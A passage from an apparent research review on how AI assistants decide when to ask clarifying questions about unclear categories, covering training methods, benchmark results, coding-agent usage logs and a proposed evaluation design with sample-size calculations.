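| Training method | Wins when its response came first | Wins when it came second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conversations only (STaR-GATE) | 82% | 66% | 74% |
| Contrast between best and worst only | 74% | 49% | 61% |
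| Both (TO-GATE) | 90% | 76% | 83% |

The order of the responses changed the win rate by 14 to 25 points, more than the nine-point gap between TO-GATE and STaR-GATE. Averaging the two orders should remove most of this bias. TO-GATE also trains the model to write better final responses, so its win rate doesn't measure only the quality of its questions. When Dou and Liu removed the part of the training that targets questions, the win rate fell by about six points, compared with two when they removed the part that targets final responses. The test used only ten profiles and 50 tasks.

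A newer method rewards a model directly for what it finds out. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from detailed descriptions of photographs. They split each description into details, hide one to 15 of them, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description but reveals only what the model asks about. The model then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of hidden details included.

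The training program runs 32 conversations about the same request and compares each conversation's reward with the group's average. If the average conversation recovers 50% of the hidden details, one that recovers 70% scores +20 points, and the program makes the model more likely to ask that conversation's questions in future. Details that the model can guess from the request alone raise the whole group's average, so they give no single conversation an advantage.

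The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When it could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing.

The trained model was worse at deciding how many questions to ask. When allowed to choose when to stop, it asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered less. For example, it answered the request after 1.9 fewer questions on average when the simulated user was patient. M R and colleagues had trained it with a fixed number of questions, so its training had never involved deciding when to stop.

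They also trained a version on simulated users who might stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When both versions were tested with impatient users, this one recovered 65.9% of the details and the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%, so training with impatient users gave no visible advantage.

M R and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one in 456 rounds with 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15. Similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This difference is statistically significant but small. Rounds with the trained model also took fewer answers (2.81 versus 4.90) and less time (440 seconds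 versus 534).

Counting only the questions understates the effort, because the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. A typical round contained 267 words of questions and answers, up from 195. Participants may have stopped sooner because they had already said what mattered, or because longer questions were more tiring. The study didn't measure how tiring the questions were.

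### Whether a question is needed

A model that asks good questions can still ask them when it already knows enough to act. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test this with problems that have an exact solution. Their rule is that the model should act if at least one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If *p* stands for a possible set of preferences and Γ(*p*) for the actions that are acceptable under it, the model should act whenever

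⋂_p Γ(*p*) ≠ ∅

that is, whenever the sets of acceptable actions have at least one action in common. If they don't, it should ask about the preference that makes the difference. If no action meets the user's requirements at all, more information about preferences won't help, so the model should propose the smallest permitted change to those requirements. The paper calls this "relax".

One example has four residents choosing an apartment together.

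| Resident | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apartment 4 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |
| 2 | Apartment 4 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 3 |
| 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 4 |
| 4 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 4 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 3 |

The group wants to keep its least satisfied member as happy as possible. Apartment 1 is the best choice because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice.

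Suppose the model doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1. Apartment 1 is either second or third on that resident's list, and it is the best choice for the group either way, so the model should act. Now suppose it doesn't know whether resident 1 prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. If the resident prefers apartment 2, apartment 1 becomes their last choice and apartment 2 becomes the best for the group, so the model has to ask. In both cases the model is missing one comparison by the same resident, but only the second affects the decision.

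This rule is stricter than the value of information because it ignores probabilities and the burden of asking. An assistant that followed it would ask about every receipt it might handle wrongly, even if a mistake hardly mattered. But when the rule allows the assistant to act, no answer could improve the decision, so any question it asks then wastes the user's time.

Li, Lin and colleagues wrote 4,320 prompts about apartments, meetings, sharing out objects, and matching two groups of people. The model should act in half of them. In the main test, the model gives one response, with no simulated user, and a program compares its decision with the exact solution. The table shows results for three models from 2026.

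| Model | Correct decisions | Errors when it should act | Errors when it should ask or relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it already had enough information to act. Only 49 of those 303 were on tasks with a missing preference, where its error rate was about 7%, so most were not unnecessary questions about preferences. Another 123 were on tasks that left the group's objective unclear, for example whether to please the most people or protect the least satisfied. The other 131 were on tasks with firm requirements that the model could have met as they stood.

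### How the instructions change the result

The error rates depended heavily on how the prompt described the required response. Li, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 1,080 further tasks, designed so that certain superficial features wouldn't reveal whether to act. With the original wording, the model made the right decision 86.2% of the time. When the prompt also specified the permitted decisions and the exact form of the response, its accuracy rose to 99.2%. On the tasks with a missing preference, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 98.9%.

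The additional instructions contained no new facts about the problem, but they may have led the model to work through parts it would otherwise have skipped. On a sample of 2,160 of the main tasks, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% with the clearer format, and to 97.6% when the prompt also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible set of preferences. Asking for this evidence amounts to asking the model to apply the rule. A developer could do the same by having an assistant write down what it would do under each reading of "promotional" before it decides whether to ask the user.

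Other changes had less consistent effects. Reminding the model that it could ask or propose a change made little difference once the format was clear. When the prompt listed four complete responses to choose from, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini improved, but Claude's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.4%.

A strict response format can also make a model look incapable. In a two-step version of the test, the model had to ask a question or propose a change, then act after receiving a reply. The checking program rejected 501 of Gemini's 540 first responses because the model had put formatting marks around them. GPT-6 Astra completed 99% of the same tasks. A benchmark's rate of unnecessary questions therefore applies to one model with one set of instructions, and may not predict how often the same model asks questions in a product.

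### When the answer comes late

The timing of a question matters when an assistant carries out many steps. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for office, programming and data tasks, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the model normally took with full instructions. The model couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measured how useful it was at each point, not how well the model noticed that it was missing.

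The experiment covered 84 tasks from three benchmarks and more than 6,000 runs. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on all the tasks, and a fourth, DeepSeek V3.2, worked only on those from the MCP-Atlas benchmark. Each model had three attempts at a task under each condition. The table covers two of the benchmarks and gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A missing goal might be the format of a report, and a missing input might be the location of the data.

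| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

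On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks in which a model uses software tools, information about the goal was very useful 10% of the way through a task but had lost about three quarters of its benefit by 30%. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but hadn't named a format, and the models chose the wrong one. When the correction came at 10%, the model used the right format from the start. When it came halfway through, two of three models had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

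Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful for longer, until about halfway through the task. The evidence for this on MCP-Atlas is thin, because providing the information 30% or 50% of the way through raised the success rate by only 0.03 over providing none, a difference of about one case in 28. They also state in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than no clarification, but on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, late information still helped considerably. On the third benchmark, a simulated company, the models failed most tasks even with full instructions, so timing made little visible difference.

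Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound:

VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*))

Here VoI(*t*) is the value of the information at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the work so far that depends on that information and can't be undone. Suppose the mailbox holds 40 charity appeals, and the assistant permanently deletes ten before it learns that the user wants to keep all of them. The answer can then save at most three quarters of the appeals. If the assistant had moved those ten to a folder instead, it could restore them, and the answer would lose little of its value.

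An early question can also be wasted, because an assistant may ask about charity appeals and then find none in the mailbox. It could first scan the mail without changing anything, then ask before permanently deleting any of it.

### How often models ask when they have the choice

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 per model, in which models could question a simulated user whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the task and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

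GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions. The experiment doesn't establish that this was too often, though the paper calls the model an "over-clarifier". Every task lacked some information, and the prompt told the models that critical details might be missing and that they should ask for them. Some of the gaps were harmless, so the ideal rate was probably below 100%, but not necessarily below 52%. Gemini clearly failed to follow the prompt when it didn't ask.

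These sessions' results can't settle the matter either. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its tasks and Claude 11%, even though Claude asked less often. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may have been better at the tasks themselves.

These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which rarely missed a necessary question in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* The tests also differ. Li, Lin and colleagues put the whole problem in one prompt and told the model that it could ask questions. In the company tasks, a model had to notice a gap while using several programs. The same model could easily ask too many questions in the first situation and too few in the second.

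### Missing facts and unclear categories

Most of these tests remove a fact that the simulated user can simply state.

| Test | What the model has to find out | Is it a category line? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | The identity of one thing | No |
| Film tastes | What kinds of film someone likes | Partly, but clear cases are enough |
| STaR-GATE and TO-GATE | Personal details that affect a response | No |
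| Hidden image details | Facts about a picture | No |
| *Ask, Relax, or Act?* | A ranking, a group objective, or whether requirements can be met | No |
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | A goal, a data source, a rule or some background | Only where the rule limits which items count |

The last test is most relevant to category lines when the missing information is a rule about which items to include, such as a date range or a threshold. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying some kind of missing rule or limit at 10% raised success from 0.56 to 0.81, and supplying it at 90% still raised it to 0.68. But the simulated user could state the exact rule. Someone who wants promotional emails deleted usually has no such rule, so the assistant has to infer one from their answers about individual messages.

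A missing fact is also easier to learn because one answer can supply it, as when the assistant asks which colour a car should be. If the assistant asks whether to delete one charity appeal, it still has to decide what else the answer applies to, since two concepts that give the same result for that appeal may give different results for the next. In the image test, a model could do well by going through the obvious gaps one by one, without noticing that a word in the request had two meanings.

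Simulated users also make questions look more useful than they would be with people. Most simulated users answer every question, and their answers come from a profile that stays the same however many questions they get. People often change their answers about borderline cases, so tests on simulated users most overstate the benefit of methods that ask mainly about those cases.

The algorithm in the 1992 handwriting experiment worked when a computer answered its questions but failed when people did, and none of the newer tests repeats that comparison for a category. M R and colleagues tested their model with people, but the participants could see the photograph the whole time, so they always knew the answer and nothing they saw could change what they were supposed to want.

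A simulated user may also be too similar to the model that questions it. If a profile doesn't mention charity appeals, the model playing the user will probably fill the gap with a typical view, which a questioner trained on similar text can guess fairly easily. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model answered, which somewhat reduces this concern, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person with unusual tastes.

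Patience is hard to simulate too. M R and colleagues simulated an impatient user that stopped at a random point, regardless of how good the questions were. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better questioner, and the researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said what matters. The simulated user can't reproduce this, so a model trained on it doesn't learn how its questions affect a person's willingness to continue.

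## Records of how deployed assistants ask and how users respond

Real users can ignore a question, lose patience or give up on the task, and companies that run assistants can see some of this in their logs. Several large sets of records from 2026 cover coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands. These agents also have to interpret categories with unclear boundaries. For example, if a programmer tells an agent to delete unused code, it has to decide whether a function that only the tests call counts as unused.

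### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It compares how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often people interrupted it, for tasks of different complexity.

The agent's questions and users' interruptions both became more frequent as tasks grew more complex, but questions increased faster. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic shows the rates in a chart, and the only written percentages come from a secondary source, Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI agents. It reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, where a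 turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. These figures fit Anthropic's summary, reposted by CFA UK, which says that the agent asks more than twice as often as people interrupt on such tasks. If 16.4% is right, the agent asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

Complexity is a poor guide to whether a request is ambiguous. A programmer may specify exactly what a complex program like a compiler should do, while a simple request to delete promotional emails can leave it unclear whether some emails count as promotional. The agent may therefore ask more questions on complex tasks without being any better at noticing unclear categories. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

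Claude, the company's language model, sorted the reasons for stops and interruptions in samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the five most common reasons for each.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
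| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that share holds for the most complex tasks, such questions came up in about 2% of turns. But questions about category lines could also appear in other rows of the table. An agent that asks whether "unused" means "never called" or "called only by tests" is offering a choice, and one that checks before deleting a doubtful function is asking for approval. Many questions in those rows must have been about other things, such as which software library to use, so the table doesn't show how many concerned a category line.

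By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many people apparently stop answering routine yes/no questions and watch for mistakes instead.

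Programmers can monitor an assistant's work more easily than someone using one to clear a mailbox could. They can run the code and see whether it works, but the mailbox's owner may not notice that the receipt for their headphones is missing until the headphones break.

### Independent records from public projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work. The sessions come from eight widely used coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, but the main figures on questions and interruptions cover only Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users therefore interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them for clarification,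 the reverse of what Anthropic found.

The two groups may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions the agent asks through a dedicated tool, which the agents used about four times per hundred prompts. Anthropic's categories seem broad enough to include cases where an agent ends its turn by asking for a password in ordinary text. The tasks in Baumann and colleagues' data may also have been simpler, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data.

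Users were much more likely to object after the agent had finished. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. A language model labeled the prompts and agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was an objection in only 79 of 100 test cases, so the true share could be quite different.

Even an accurate count of objections wouldn't show how many questions the agent should have asked. Asking the user what they wanted wouldn't have prevented a crash caused by a coding error. The "correction" label covers both a user who points out that the agent changed the wrong file and one who decides to try another approach. A question might have prevented the first problem, but the second user may not have known what they wanted until they saw the result.

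Baumann and colleagues grouped prompts by topic and found the highest rates of objection, both 74%, in work on the visible parts of websites and apps and in debugging version-control records. People may object to the first kind of work because they find it hard to describe how a screen should look before they see it, but taste matters much less in the second.

Some interruptions are answers to what the agent has proposed. Claude Code can write a plan and show it to the user before changing any files. This step made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. The plan works like a stated definition that the user can accept or reject, so a user who stops the agent there may have corrected a wrong guess before the agent acted on it. Counting all interruptions as failures would miss these corrections.

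### What silence can mean

An agent also makes many decisions that the user never comments on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to attribute each important decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

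When a user plans a task and an agent decides how to carry it out, it can be hard to tell where the user draws a category line. If a user asks the agent to delete unused files, the agent may decide which files count as unused. If the user doesn't object, they may agree with the agent's choice, not care about it, or not have looked.

Users who say nothing may also have given up. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by novices failed without the agent writing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of those by more experienced users. SWE-chat leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent had produced. A language model scored the recorded sessions' success at 73 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and were scored zero.

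### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example similar to the mailbox one. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should also take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

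OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also says the model should favour reversible actions, keep its actions proportionate to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises, while balancing these aims against finishing quickly. For the desktop, that could mean moving the doubtful files to a folder instead of deleting them.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the rules in an earlier version of the spec. The rule was a guideline, which context can override even if the user doesn't mention it. For instance, if a user has dismissed the last five questions about newsletters, the model could reasonably state its assumption about the next newsletter and carry on. Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time than asking a question, but it prevents a mistake only if the user reads it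 in time to correct it.

OpenAI's advice covers whether the user's answer could change the action and how serious a mistake would be, which are two parts of the value-of-information calculation. But it sets no threshold for when to ask, and OpenAI says its guidance on grey areas isn't a mechanical rule. In its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also generally favours good judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic says separately that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

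Relying on judgment lets a model adapt to the user and the task, but makes its behaviour harder to check. Controlled tests with exact solutions can identify an unnecessary question, but these documents don't specify whether asking in 3% of turns is too much or too little. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a model that asks too rarely may not match the spec yet.

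### What would make the records more informative

Comparing turns in which the agent asked with turns in which it didn't can be misleading, because an agent may ask mainly when a task is unclear. Suppose users correct 5% of the agent's results on clear tasks. On unclear tasks, they correct 40% if the agent guesses and 20% if it asks first. If the agent asks about every unclear task and no clear ones, users will correct its results after 20% of the turns with a question and 5% of those without. Asking will appear to quadruple the correction rate, even though it halves the rate on unclear tasks.

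A developer could avoid this problem by varying at random whether the agent asks. Whenever the agent had prepared a question about a category line and the action was reversible, the product would show the question half the time and otherwise let the agent act on its best guess. The difference in later corrections would show how many mistakes the questions prevented. The developer could compare this with the time people spent answering, although logs don't record the mental effort that participants reported in experiments. Reliably detecting a fall in corrections from 20% to 15% would take about 900 cases in each half. At three questions per hundred turns, that is about 60,000 turns if every question qualifies, which is few for a widely used assistant.

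The developer also needs to link each correction to the guess that caused it. SWE-chat does part of this by tracing the agent's code, line by line, into the version that the programmer saved. About 59% of the code survived, and programmers deleted about 30%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code had not reappeared in any form. But a deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the request, wrote bad code, or did what the programmer asked before the programmer had a change of mind.

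An email assistant's records would be more useful if they showed, for each doubtful message, which readings of "promotional" the assistant considered, which one it acted on, and whether it considered asking the user. If the user later restored a receipt, the developer could see which guess was wrong. The developer could also ask a random sample of users to review a few doubtful decisions about messages that nobody restored. This would be more work for those users, but it would reveal some of the mistakes that users hadn't noticed.

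## How to design an evaluation of boundary questions

Researchers usually can't tell from logs where a user would have drawn the line, so they have to ask people directly to learn whether an assistant found it. To test an email assistant on the instruction "delete the promotional emails", they could randomly assign participants to four groups and hold two sessions with each participant, two weeks apart.

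| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions | Label emails | Answer the assistant's questions, then label the emails again |
| Control | Label emails | Do an unrelated task, label the emails again, then answer the assistant's questions |
| Random questions | Label emails | Answer randomly selected questions, then label the emails again |
| Written description | Label emails | Describe what to delete, then label the emails again |

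The assistant asks about emails from one mailbox and participants label emails from another, so it can't score well just by repeating their answers.

### Separating the borderline emails

Suppose the test mailbox holds 900 clear emails and 100 borderline ones. An assistant that is right about every clear email and half the borderline ones scores 95% overall, though it does no better than chance on the borderline emails. If good questions raise its borderline score from 50% to 70%, the overall score rises only to 97%. The researchers should therefore report the two scores separately. They still need some clear emails, because an assistant that has learned the wrong concept may handle the borderline cases well but get a clear one wrong, for example by deleting a boarding pass.

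An evaluation that uses only emails the assistant is unsure about would miss those it is confidently wrong about. A separate group of people could instead label the whole mailbox twice. Comparing the two rounds would distinguish emails on which people disagree with each other but have settled views, as most students did about chess, from emails that the same person labels differently each time.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) propose sorting items this way. They also had two researchers read each item and judge whether it was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, and their judgments didn't explain how consistent people's labels were, so reading the emails is no substitute for having people label them twice.

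### The consistency ceiling

Even a perfect model of the user's line will disagree with some of the user's labels, because people make mistakes. Suppose a user repeats 80% of their borderline labels, and each label has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. Two labels for the same email match if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.8

This simplifies to *e*² − *e* + 0.1 = 0, which gives *e* = (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 0.11. (The other solution, 0.89, would mean the user is usually wrong.) A perfect model therefore agrees with about 89% of the labels. This is more than 80% because the model makes no mistakes, while both sets of the user's labels contain some.

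Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use the same idea to correct scores. They define a person's *primary label* as the one that the person would give most often over many repetitions, and estimate from repeated questions how often a label differs from it. If an assistant matches a share *t* of the user's primary labels, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's, it agrees with a share *a* of the labels the user actually gave:

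*a* = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*

Rearranging gives *t* = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). An assistant that agrees with 75% of the labels therefore matches about 82% of the user's real views.

The 89% ceiling is a best case, because some emails are harder than others. If the user always gives the same labels to 60 borderline emails and is equally likely to give either label to the other 40, the repeat rate is again 80%, but a perfect model agrees with only 80% of the labels. Other mixtures with the same repeat rate give ceilings between 80% and 89%.

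When assistants score near the ceiling, the differences between them may be noise. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate film trailers several times, and only 35% rated consistently. The ranking of three recommendation methods changed depending on which round of ratings the researchers scored them against. One method was the best possible by construction, but it sometimes came second.

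People also contradict themselves more the longer they wait before relabelling, according to two studies that Abercrombie and colleagues review. In their own experiment, 16 people relabelled contested texts after two weeks and gave the same label 74% of the time. If participants relabel emails on the same day, some will remember their answers and appear more consistent than they are. Of the more than 80,000 papers in an archive on language processing, fewer than 0.07% reported how often labellers agreed with themselves.

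*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that relabelling takes time and money and can make people careless or tired. A few emails with an obvious answer, such as the sister's letter, can show who has stopped reading. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used pairs of identical texts for this purpose, and repeated some pairs in reverse order after a delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, which is an easier standard to meet than repeating a "delete" or "keep" exactly.

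Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that labellers may agree because they all misinterpret a concept in the same way. One person can also repeatedly misinterpret a concept in the same way, so the test question should be "Should the assistant delete this?" instead of "Is this promotional?"

### Labels before and after the questions

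Scoring the assistant against labels from the first session shows whether it discovered a line the user already had. If the user gives the labels after the questions, the assistant also gets credit for changing the user's mind. Both Li and colleagues and Wang, Stretcu and colleagues collected their test labels only after the questions.

The control group shows how much this matters. Its members answer the assistant's questions only after the second labelling, so the questions can't influence either set of labels. Suppose the assistant agrees with the borderline labels as follows.

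| Group | First labels | Second labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions | 74% | 84% |
| Control | 74% | 76% |

The assistant found participants' existing category lines equally well in both groups. Agreement rose by 2 points in the control group, perhaps because participants gave their second labels on the same day as their answers. It rose by 10 points among people who answered the questions first, so the questions' effect on their labels accounts for about 8 of those points.

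That effect may be welcome, because someone who has just thought carefully about charity appeals may have reached a view they will keep. The researchers could check by having both groups label the emails again two weeks later. If people return to their original labels, the questions influenced them only briefly. A lasting change could still come from a leading question, so the researchers should also vary the wording at random. If people who read "Is this an advert?" end up drawing a different line from those who read "Would you miss this?", the wording affected where they drew it.

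Labelling an email is much like answering a membership question, so the first session might also change people's minds. A small extra group that skips that session would show whether this happens.

### Burden and loss

Researchers should time the whole exchange, including reading and typing, because one long question can take more effort than three short ones. They also need users to rate the effort, since an easy question and an annoying one may take equally long. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of a customer-service agent. Its survey asked separately about the number of questions and the effort of answering them.

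The results should include abandoned sessions. If a third of users give up and the researchers analyse only the rest, an assistant that asks too many questions may look better than one whose users all finish. The researchers can instead score each abandoned session by what the assistant would have done with the mailbox when the user left.

Some answers make no difference to what the assistant does. To find them, the researchers can rerun the assistant with the opposite answer and see whether it treats any email differently. Checking only whether the user's actual answer changed the plan would miss some useful questions. If the assistant was already going to keep a receipt, the answer "keep" changes nothing, but the question was still useful if "delete" would have changed its decision. The researchers should also try changing two answers at once, because some answers matter only in combination,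 such as whether the warranty has expired and whether the user has filed a tax return.

Measuring agreement with the user's labels counts every mistake equally. Suppose, as before, that wrongly deleting an email causes a loss of 30 and wrongly keeping one a loss of 5. Three assistants handle the 100 borderline emails.

| Assistant | Wrong deletions | Wrong keeps | Agreement | Loss from mistakes |
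|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 80% | 200 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 80% | 500 |
| C | 0 | 25 | 75% | 125 |

Assistant C agrees with the user least often but causes the smallest loss. Asking questions also adds to the loss. If each question adds 2, and C asked 50 questions while A asked 10, C's total loss is 225 and A's is 220, so A is slightly better.

Because the true losses are uncertain, the researchers should report which losses would change the ranking. Not counting the questions, A is better than C only if a wrong deletion is less than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong keep.

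Participants should also review what the assistant did, because an automatic check can miss what matters to them. Zhou and colleagues used a test in which a program compares the company's final records with the expected ones. Customers considered 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some customers may not have noticed an error in the records, so researchers need both measures.

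### Cases where no question is needed

An assistant that asks about everything never misses a necessary question. To penalize unnecessary questions, researchers can pair each case that needs a question with a nearly identical one that doesn't. For example, if the user has said to delete the charity appeal and keep the receipt, and the mailbox also contains a paid newsletter, the assistant should ask about the newsletter. It should act without asking if researchers remove the newsletter and there are no similar emails.

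If each pair has one case where the assistant should ask and one where it shouldn't, an assistant that always asks or never asks gets half the decisions right but no pairs. In the matched pairs of Li, Lin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra made 92.6% of single decisions correctly but got both right in only 85.6% of pairs. Its error rates on the two kinds of case predict the pair score almost exactly, so scoring by pair mainly stops a good result on one kind from hiding a bad result on the other.

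The researchers have to decide which cases need a question, and they can't rely on the assistant's own probabilities to do this because those may be the source of its mistakes. They can instead calculate the value of information from a separate group's labels and the losses that participants report.

### What to compare the assistant with

Two baselines need no extra participants, because the researchers can score both against labels they already have. In the first, the assistant acts on the instruction without asking any questions. In the second, it does what most people in the separate labelling group would want.

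A baseline that always predicts the most common answer can be hard to beat. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), language models predicted how individuals would answer a social survey. The baseline was right 59.3% of the time, and a model given a person's age, gender, politics and similar facts was right 60.4%.

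Predicting the majority view leaves much room for improvement when people disagree. Toxic-comment classifiers score up to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but Gordon and colleagues calculate that even a classifier that always predicted the majority's label would score only 0.73 against individuals' own views.

The random-questions group shows whether choosing questions carefully helps. The comparison is fairer if this group gets the same number of questions, drawn only from borderline emails. If nine emails in ten are clear, most questions drawn from the whole mailbox would be pointless, and almost any method would beat them. People in the written-description group should get as much time to write as others spend answering questions. The same model should sort the emails in every group, so that differences between models don't affect the comparison.

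### How many participants

Suppose chosen questions raise agreement on borderline emails by five points compared with random questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 · (*σ*/*δ*)²

participants, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their scores. With 100 test emails and an average score near 75%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If people also differ by 8 points because some have more unusual lines than others, the two combine to about 9.1 points.

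| Gain in measured agreement | Participants per group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 145 |
| 5 points | 52 |
| 10 points | 13 |

With this much variation, an experiment with groups of 19 to 31 people, like Li and colleagues', would reliably detect only gains of about 6 to 8 points or more. With groups of four or five, like Wang, Stretcu and colleagues', the gain would have to be about 17 points or more. Adding test emails helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the differences between people.

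Errors in the labels also shrink the measured gain. With an error rate of 11%, a real improvement of five points appears as 3.9 points, and the number of participants needed rises from 52 to 87 per group. The researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for the assistant's score for each person before it asks any questions. If that score has a correlation of 0.6 with the final one, they need 36% fewer participants, or about 56 per group.

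Some people won't come back for the second session. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 of the 30 participants completed both rounds. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 105 people per group, or 420 in total. They should also choose the main comparison in advance, because with four groups and several measures, some difference is likely to look significant by chance.

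### Checking simulated users against people

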